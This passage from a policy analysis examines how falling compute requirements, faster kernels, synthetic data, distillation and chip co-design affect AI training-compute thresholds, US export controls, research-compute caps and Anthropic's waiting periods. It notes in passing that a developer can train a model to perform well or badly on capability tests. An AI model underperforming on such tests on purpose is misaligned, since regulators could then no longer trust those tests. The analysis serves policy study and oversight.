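The table applies this to three of the growth rates discussed earlier. The 1.57× gain comes from the experiment comparing datasets and model recipes from 2019 to 2025. The 3× gain is close to Forethought's estimate for pretraining, and 10× is Ho's best guess for all software progress.

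| Gain per year | Cost after three years, from 10^25 FLOP | Time for a capability that costs 10^26 to cost 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 2.6 × 10^24 | 5.1 years |
| 3× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.1 years |
| 10× | 10^22 | 1 year |

If the compute needed to train a model of a given capability fell 10× a year, a model that would now have to meet the EU's strictest rules could, in three years, fall below even the 10^23 FLOP threshold for general-purpose models. The Commission can still treat a model below that threshold as general-purpose if it is unusually versatile.

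If automated research doubled the pace, three years would bring six years of progress, and the training compute needed would fall to 6.7 × 10^23 at the slowest rate, 1.4 × 10^22 at the middle rate and 10^19 at the fastest. The last figure is hard to believe, because that much compute is enough today only for a tiny model like the largest in the dataset experiment. Either the fastest rate can't continue that long or it partly reflects something other than training efficiency, such as larger runs. The slowest rate is also uncertain, because it comes from that experiment's small runs.

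### Faster kernels and chips push more runs over

Improvements to kernels, compilers and chips mostly change how quickly and cheaply a developer can perform FLOP, not how many FLOP a capability requires. On 10,000 chips at 40% utilisation, a training run reaches 10^25 FLOP after 29 days and costs about $21 million at $3 per chip-hour. If better kernels raised utilisation to 50%, the run would reach 10^25 FLOP in 23 days and cost about $17 million.

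A start-up with $18 million to spend would therefore have stayed under the threshold with the old kernels, at 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP, but would pass it with the new ones, at 1.1 × 10^25. The extra training would make its model somewhat better, so passing the threshold would still reflect a real gain in capability. But the start-up would now have to do the same kind of risk assessment as companies that spend a hundred times as much.

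Lower precision has the same effect, since the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision. Moving from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic might halve the cost of a run without changing its count. The Commission also leaves out calculations that a developer repeats only to save memory, so software that repeats them to relieve a memory bottleneck doesn't bring a model closer to the threshold.

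### Who reaches a capability, and when

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects of greater efficiency. More developers can afford a given capability (the access effect), and each developer gets a more capable model for the same investment (the performance effect). The largest investors start ahead, so they tend to reach new capabilities first.

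Suppose three developers can use 2 × 10^26, 2 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^24 FLOP for a training run, and that a dangerous capability would take 6 × 10^26 FLOP with today's methods. If efficiency triples every year and each developer's compute stays fixed, the largest developer reaches the capability after one year, the middle one after 3.1 years and the smallest after 5.2. When the middle developer does, the largest can train a model with ten times the effective compute.

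All three laws would cover the largest developer's model. Only the EU's would cover the middle one, and none would automatically cover the smallest. The thresholds therefore catch a capability when it first appears but may miss it as it spreads. That still gives governments some warning, and the length of the warning depends on the pace of progress:

years between two developers = log(ratio of their budgets) / log(annual efficiency gain)

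If efficiency triples each year, a tenfold difference in budgets produces a gap of 2.1 years. If automated research doubled the pace, so that efficiency improved ninefold each year, the gap would shrink to just over one year. Governments could see the leaders as easily as before but would have half as long to use what they learned from them.

### What if the gains stay secret?

The example assumes that all three developers get each improvement at the same time. If the largest keeps its discoveries secret, its models improve while the others' costs stay the same. Secrecy therefore gives the whole performance effect to one company and delays the access effect, which slows the spread of dangerous capabilities to developers below the thresholds.

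Secrecy makes the leader's FLOP count harder to interpret. Suppose public methods improve 3× a year and one company's private methods improve 10×. After two years, the company needs about one-eleventh of the compute outsiders would expect. With 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just under the European threshold, it could match a model that takes 10^26 FLOP with public methods. The company would usually have little reason to stop below the threshold, since more compute would make the model better. A specialised or inexpensive model is more likely to end up under it.

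Regulators might not notice if developers get more capability from each FLOP. Developers notifying the European Commission have to give the number of FLOP to two significant figures and explain the estimate, but they don't have to report how much capability each FLOP produces. The Commission's strong advice to describe a model's architecture, data and training techniques applies only to developers who contest the model's classification. In California, developers can remove trade secrets from the documents they publish, as long as they describe the redactions and keep the full version for five years. Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, among other material, from METR's assessment, which suggests that companies regard this information as especially sensitive.

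Secret methods can also leak all at once. If a company gained a ninefold advantage over two years and someone then stole or published its methods, other developers' costs would fall ninefold within months. Regulators would have little time to adjust a threshold that had seemed to be working.

### What goes into the count

The European Commission tells developers, as a general rule, to count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. The rule is hard to apply because much of the work that improves a model now happens outside the main pretraining run.

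Synthetic data alone can change whether a model crosses a compute threshold. The model with 100 billion weights needs 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train on 10 trillion tokens. Suppose 2 trillion of those tokens came from a larger model with 500 billion weights, and the developer kept only one in five of the tokens that model wrote. The larger model then had to write 10 trillion tokens. At about 2 FLOP per weight per token, that takes 10^25 FLOP and brings the total to 1.6 × 10^25.

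The Commission counts all the compute used to generate the synthetic data, including the discarded text, as long as the data stays private. If the data is public, nobody has to count that compute, because developers may be unable to tell the data apart from other public text. The developer could therefore bring the count back down to 6 × 10^24 by publishing the dataset, without changing the model. SB 53's list of what compute counts doesn't mention synthetic data.

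SB 53 mentions reinforcement learning. The Commission gives no specific rule for the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning, but its treatment of discarded data suggests that failed attempts count toward training compute. If a model learns from one attempt in four, each useful token takes about 8 FLOP per weight to generate, including the wasted attempts, and 6 to learn from. If agents wrote tasks of exactly the right difficulty, no attempt would be wasted and the total would fall from 14 to 8. In this example, better tasks lower the compute counted for reinforcement learning by 43% without making the model less capable.

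When a model is distilled from a larger one, the Commission leaves the larger model's training compute out of the smaller model's count. A model trained with 10^26 FLOP might be distilled into one that takes 5 × 10^24, including the compute used to generate its training text. If one company owns both, the Commission might treat them as a single model, because it considers everything a developer does after a large pretraining run part of the same model's lifecycle. If another company trained the smaller model on the larger one's outputs, the smaller model would have its own, much lower count. New York's original law also covered models distilled from larger ones if their compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, but the final law defines a frontier model by the number of operations.

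A company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it can use a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP for an ordinary general-purpose model. The agent in *PostTrainBench* that beat Google's own version of a model at calling software functions used at most 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. That was a narrow skill, whereas the Commission is looking for significant changes in generality, capability or risk. But as post-training becomes more efficient, companies will be able to make larger changes with the same compute.

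In July 2025, the Commission published wording that excludes from the count compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research into more efficient training. If agents run the experiments, interpret them and change the training recipe, it is unclear whether the exclusion still applies. For small experiments this hardly matters, since the roughly 10,000 speedrun-sized runs by Prime Intellect's agents would total only about 3 × 10^21 FLOP. But if a company's agents used as much compute for research as its final run did, including their experiments would double the count.

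### Compute spent when people use the model

A developer can also improve answers after training by letting a model think longer or make many attempts and combine them. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares the existing training-compute rules and finds that none imposes a duty based on compute used this way.

Non-model gains can substitute for a large amount of training compute. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) describes a method called recursive self-aggregation that allowed a model with four billion weights to perform about as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. A model that small would need more than 400 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. This substitution has limits, and one comparison doesn't show that the small model is as good as the larger ones at everything.

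Faster kernels and chips push more training runs over the thresholds, but they also make it cheaper to get better answers from a model that stayed under them. Inference chips such as OpenAI's Jalapeño mainly have the second effect. SB 53 requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risks of using their own frontier models internally, which could include having thousands of copies do research. But that duty applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations.

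### Should the threshold go up or down?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes the critic Hooker, who calls hard-coded thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk" because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Distillation, compute at time of use and falling compute requirements for training all support that objection and suggest that a threshold of 10^25 FLOP is becoming too high.

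Many European critics think the EU's training-compute threshold for "systemic" AI models is too low. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to reduce the burden on their own companies. The following April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) said that tens of models were likely to exceed the threshold in the coming months.

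One group wants the threshold to keep covering models with a fixed capability, so it has to fall as efficiency improves. The other wants it to cover only the most advanced models, so it has to rise as the largest runs grow. With efficiency improving 3× a year, the first goal would require lowering the threshold from 10^25 to 3.7 × 10^23 over three years. If the largest runs grew 4.1× a year, the second would require raising it to 6.9 × 10^26 over the same period. The two results differ by a factor of about 1,900, so no single adjustment could satisfy both groups.

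The European Commission has in effect chosen the second goal. It interprets "high-impact capabilities" as those of the most advanced models at the time, not a fixed level. That makes enforcement manageable. A run of 3.7 × 10^23 FLOP costs under $800,000 at $3 per chip-hour, so a threshold that low could cover a very large number of developers. But a capability that was dangerous in 2026 will still be dangerous after newer models surpass it.

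Defenders reply that a threshold doesn't have to stay fixed or work alone. The AI Act requires the Commission to adjust the threshold when technical progress requires it. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, based on factors such as its data, users, autonomy and access to tools. In New York, the Department of Financial Services has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

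In principle, this answers the objection to thresholds, but regulators still have to use these powers. The EU's threshold was still 10^25 in July 2026, and Bertuzzi found that the Commission hadn't committed to updating it. Designating a small model also depends on someone noticing it, which is harder if its developer has no duty to report. Even above the threshold, regulators rely heavily on what companies tell them. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes a November open letter asking the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims about their compute use.

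### Capability, spending and the developer

Testing capabilities directly would avoid the problem of changing efficiency. The AI Act already allows this, and the Commission can add benchmarks to the threshold. But tests happen after much of the training is done, they can miss abilities that a better prompt or more thinking time would reveal, and a developer can train a model to do well or badly on them. *Training Compute Thresholds* treats capability tests as a supplement to compute thresholds. This seems right, because the FLOP estimate can determine which models to test and when to begin.

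*Training Compute Thresholds* also considers effective compute highly promising. A threshold in effective compute would stay tied to a fixed capability as algorithms improved. But regulators could apply it only if they knew each company's efficiency, and even the industry-wide estimates Ho collected vary enormously. In a more practical version, each developer would train a small series of models with a public reference recipe and with its own, then report the difference. The results would show how the gain changes with scale, at least for small runs, without requiring the developer to publish its methods.

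Spending is easier to audit than FLOP, and New York's original law defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. But a fixed spending threshold stops covering a given capability even sooner than a FLOP threshold does, because better chips and kernels also lower the cost of each FLOP. At $3 per chip-hour and 40% utilisation, a run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $208 million. If algorithmic efficiency tripled and the cost of a FLOP fell by a factor of 1.4 each year, the same capability would cost $2.8 million after three years.

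| Gain | FLOP threshold | Threshold for spending on a run | Revenue test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms and data | The same capability falls below it | The same capability falls below it | No direct effect |
| Kernels and chips | More runs pass it | A run of the same size may fall below it | No direct effect |
| Better answers from more compute at time of use | No effect | No effect | No direct effect |

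Regulating the developer avoids most of these problems. A company's revenue doesn't fall when its methods improve, and large companies are likely to see the performance effect first. SB 53 partly takes this approach with its test of $500 million in revenue, but the test applies only to companies that have also trained, or begun to train, a model above 10^26 FLOP. A company with $10 billion in revenue that matched the best models using 5 × 10^25 FLOP would be exempt from the law's duties for frontier developers. Removing the FLOP condition would cover that company, but the law would then also apply to large firms whose models pose little risk, and it would still miss a well-funded start-up with nothing to sell yet.

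## What each kind of gain does to controls on chips

Governments can also regulate chips before anyone trains a model on them. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) points out that chips are physical objects a government can count and withhold, while data and algorithms are easy to copy. Automated research lets a developer do more with the same number of chips, and most chip controls don't measure that increase.

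### The controls in late 2026

| Control | What it counts | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| US export licences | Peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth of each chip | In force |
| US remote-access licences | Peak arithmetic that a data centre provides to Chinese companies | In force since 19 November |
| Location checks | Where each exported chip is | Bill before Congress |
| Reporting of large clusters | Peak operations per second | President Trump revoked the 2023 US order in January 2025 |
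| Caps on research compute | Share of chip-hours spent on improving capabilities | Proposals only |
| Waiting period | Days before a new model can do capabilities research | Anthropic's voluntary experiment |

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls, rates a chip by its total processing performance, or TPP. TPP is the chip's peak rate, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800.

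In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* also set a limit on memory bandwidth. It allows case-by-case review of exports to China for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 billion bytes per second. Chips that don't meet both limits face a presumption of denial, as do chips that meet them but are shipped from a third country. The H100 is under both limits, with a bandwidth of 3,350 billion bytes per second. Nvidia's Rubin is far over the bandwidth limit, at up to 22,000 billion bytes per second.

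BIS (2026) announced a rule in November to stop Chinese companies from getting around the export limits by renting restricted chips abroad. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12 million TPP (about 760 H100s) to companies based in China or other embargoed countries. BIS adds up the capacity of "linked" data centres, which share work as a single system. Data centres already over the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, although qualifying US companies are exempt if the exporter reports the sale.

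Smugglers ignore licences, so Congress is considering the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a March version of the bill that would give the government up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists inspections, company attestations and location signals as the options.

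A server at a known address can check a chip's location by sending it a challenge and timing the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a reply within 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,000 kilometres of the server. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster says Nvidia privately told him it could meet them. Rehman's main worry is that an owner who knows when the bill's "periodic" inspections are coming can move the chips first.

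Negotiators may add the bill to the annual defence package, whose final text is due this month. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee endorsed the chip bills on 3 December.

### Kernels make each chip count for more

None of these controls counts utilisation. If better kernels raise it from 35% to 45%, 10,000 chips do the work that would previously have taken

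10,000 × 45 / 35 ≈ 12,900 chips

A data centre at the remote-access limit would gain the equivalent of about 220 H100s and still not need a licence. An inspector would find the same number of chips in the same place. But the gain can't exceed about 2.4× for H100s that start at 35%.

Chip limits also give developers a reason to do this work. In 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 cores on each chip for communication and arranged the work so that messages travelled while the other cores computed, which hid much of the delay from the slower links.

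Automated kernel writing might do more for Chinese chips than for Nvidia's. Better tiling has already made matrix multiplication faster on Huawei's Ascend chips, and hardware that fewer engineers have tuned probably has more room for such improvements. Part of Nvidia's advantage is its large library of good kernels. A Chinese company could give agents the manuals for an Ascend chip, as Meta does for its MTIA chips. Export controls would then rely less on differences in software and more on differences in the chips themselves.

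### Co-design finds what the metric leaves out

Nvidia designed the H800 to fall outside the US rule of October 2022. The rule covered chips that had both a high arithmetic rate and fast links, so Nvidia slowed the links. A year later the US dropped the test for link speed, which restricted the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has only about 15% of the H100's peak arithmetic rate but reads 4 trillion bytes per second from memory, more than the H100.

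That design made the H20 much slower than the H100 at prefill but slightly faster at decode. In the earlier example of a 70-billion-weight model with a 90,000-token prompt, four H20s would need about 40 seconds of arithmetic to process the prompt, compared with six for four H100s. For each new token, the H20s need at least 10.6 milliseconds to read the required data, compared with 12.6 for the H100s. H20s are therefore poor chips for training but very good at writing replies, including the attempts a model makes in reinforcement learning and the output of automated AI researchers.

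The January 2026 rule partly closes this gap by counting memory bandwidth. But it counts only the bandwidth of DRAM, the memory in the stacks beside the processor, and not that of memory on the processor itself. An automated search constrained by the two export limits would presumably look for designs like the one Google's FAST found, which made up for slower main memory with more on-chip memory.

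Lower precision is another way to get more from the same TPP. The H100 performs twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, but because TPP multiplies that rate by the number of bits, the chip's TPP is about 15,800 either way. A developer who learns to train in 8 bits without losing quality therefore gets up to twice as much useful arithmetic from the same chip. DeepSeek did much of V3's training arithmetic in 8 bits.

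### Layout gains have to pass through a factory

A better floorplan can't be distributed as a software update, so someone has to take the new design to one of the few factories able to make it. OpenAI's Jalapeño took about 16 months to reach that stage. This gives governments time to react and a small number of factories to monitor. US rules presume that an advanced logic chip is a restricted data-centre chip unless the companies involved can show otherwise, and Morrison Foerster reports that the November rule leaves factories and packaging companies fewer ways to show this.

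The gains so far are also modest, at around 10% of a block's area. The export limit covers the change if designers use the space for more arithmetic units, because that raises TPP, but it may not if they use the space for on-chip memory. Automated layout would help Chinese designers as well, and US agencies can see much less of what happens in factories in China. But a 10% saving in area doesn't make up for an older manufacturing process or a shortage of high-bandwidth memory.

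### Algorithms and data don't need to cross a border in a crate

A 10-gigabit connection could transfer the 140 GB of weights in a 70-billion-weight model in under two minutes. A new optimiser might fit on one page. The November rule also removed the export classification for model weights, which the Biden administration had created in January 2025 and the Trump administration had said it wouldn't enforce. So the US now regulates who can rent 760 H100s in Malaysia, but no longer has that classification for the weights those chips could produce.

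Even the chip limit becomes less restrictive as methods improve. At 40% utilisation, 760 H100s perform about 2.3 × 10^24 FLOP in ninety days. If algorithms and data together became three times as efficient every year, then after two years the same run would match one that used 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP with today's methods.

The limit also restricts large training runs much more than research. The series of four test runs described in the section on algorithms would take the same 760 chips about an hour. Unlike a large run, separate experiments don't need chips that work closely together, so a Chinese company could spread them over several unlinked data centres without passing the threshold at any of them.

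### Do chip limits still bind?

A shortage of chips still holds a company back, because it needs them to run both experiments and AI researchers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) calls many Chinese and open-model companies "compute-poor" and reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute last year as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026) estimates that the US has about nine times as much total compute as China, and that a leading US company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Parrack estimates that this 3.5-fold lead makes research about 1.9 times as fast at equal capability, which is roughly the square root of 3.5.

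*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) reaches a stronger conclusion: in its model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in the length of tasks that AI can complete. But the model assumes that algorithmic progress comes from experimental compute, which rules out the software feedback loop.

Barnett (2025), by contrast, presents algorithmic progress as a gap in governing AI through compute, since it raises capabilities without more chips. *Cruxes for overhang* adds that limits on compute may push developers to look for efficiency gains they would otherwise neglect. If some of those gains also work at larger scale, lifting the limits later could produce a bigger jump than if there had been no limits.

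As with training-compute thresholds, much of this disagreement is about what the controls are meant to achieve. If everyone's methods improve equally, a company whose rival has 3.5 times as many chips stays just as far behind, but it gets closer to any given dangerous capability with the chips it already has.

The current gap between the countries is consistent with the controls having a real but limited effect. By the formula in the last section, a 3.5-fold difference in compute gives a lead of about 14 months if efficiency triples every year, and about six and a half months if it rises tenfold a year. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The numbers are close enough that chips could explain the whole gap, but this isn't a clean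 test, because Chinese developers can also learn from US models' outputs and the controls have leaked badly.

AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. At roughly 1.5 kilowatts per chip, including servers and cooling, that would be about a million chips. No plausible improvement in kernels would have helped as much. The firm also counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the November rule, so customers evidently expect the new limit to matter. It thinks Chinese companies may respond by training at home and serving users from abroad.

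### Caps on research compute

Some proposals would limit the research itself, wherever the chips are. This appeals particularly to people who think research compute has driven much of the recent acceleration, as Tadepalli does. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies limit the share of their compute used to improve capabilities. Their example company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and 19% to serve customers. They roughly estimate that capping the capabilities share at 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year.

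Going from 64% to 15% cuts the compute for capabilities research to 23% of its previous level. If that reduced only the number of experiments, Greenblatt's exponents imply that software progress would continue at about half speed. But automated researchers run on the same chips. If they did nearly all the work and their number had to fall in proportion, progress would slow to about a quarter of its previous speed.

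AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests requiring companies to spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research whose results they publish. Publication matters because regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capabilities research, and a company gains little from disguising one as the other if competitors can read the results. *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary* combines a hard cap on total research compute with a progressive tax on research compute below the cap, and adds a limit on single training runs as a backstop.

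Companies could get more research out of a fixed share in several ways. The same improvement in utilisation from 35% to 45% would let a 15% allocation do as much as about 19% did before. Growth in the number of chips matters more, because if a company quadrupled its chips in a year, 15% of the new total would equal 60% of the old one, almost what the example company had before the cap. AI Futures Project acknowledges that a constant share gains most of its time at fairly low capability levels, when extra time is least useful.

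Even a requirement that companies use all their compute to serve customers wouldn't stop every gain. AI Futures Project warns that companies could generate training data beforehand and that people would keep making inference more efficient. Gains in data and kernels would therefore be the hardest to prevent, while gains in architectures and training algorithms would slow the most because they need many test runs.

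*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take extra compute for safety research from either its customers or its capabilities research. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, taking the compute from customers early on lowers the chance to 51%, within one point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. This suggests that a cap may add little beyond giving safety research more compute. But the regulator in the model limits how long any capability can be delayed, so the result is weak evidence about the long delays that supporters of caps want.

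### Checking what the chips are doing

Caps would require companies to disclose far more than a chip count. In the more detailed version of the proposal (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company would log every job along with its owner, chip type and chip-hours. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities research and everything else. The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it had not classified as capabilities research. An outside auditor would check the result.

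Sorting compute by use is harder than measuring the total. Dean and Larsen count any work that improves capabilities, so a kernel that makes serving cheaper could count because it also makes automated researchers cheaper to run. They think extra safeguards could hold the error to about 6%, even if a company tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all its compute, a company that reports using 15% for capabilities work could be using 21%.

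The logs would also link each model's internal use to the research jobs it had started. Regulators could then see how much research compute AI systems were directing. This would be a more reliable measure than Anthropic's 26% figure, which depends on Claude's ratings of tasks. Lifland argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (2026) that nearly every limit on AI research needs this kind of disclosure, including limits that don't mention compute. Otherwise a company could follow the rule on the chips that auditors see and break it on the others.

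### Anthropic's waiting period and training delay

A waiting period limits which models can do research rather than how much compute they use. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a legal "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. A significantly more capable model would have to wait 60 to 90 days before helping to improve future models. Anthropic will try a shorter wait of 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the wait could grow over time.

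Anthropic also delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's estimates of what effect the waits would have if they lasted throughout the period of rapid progress.

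| Wait before a new model can do research | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These are medians of very wide distributions. The second row assumes that the wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small model improvement. The delays add up because each new generation has to wait again.

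By contrast, the project estimates that the six-week pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research continues during the delay. It thinks this estimate is slightly too low. If software efficiency rises 10× a year, which is Ho's best guess, a run that starts six weeks late can use a recipe about 1.3 times as efficient. Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, since a company can fall six weeks behind its competitors without dangerous capabilities arriving much later.

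elifland and romeo (2026), in *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, slightly prefer caps to waiting periods but would ideally use both, because a cap slows research immediately and a wait has more effect later. The wait would also affect some kinds of research more than others. While a new model waits, older ones can keep tuning kernels and filtering data, which Amodei describes as mundane uses that go back years. The wait costs more where the newest model is much better than the last, as Claude Fable 5 was in Prime Intellect's August test of training algorithms.
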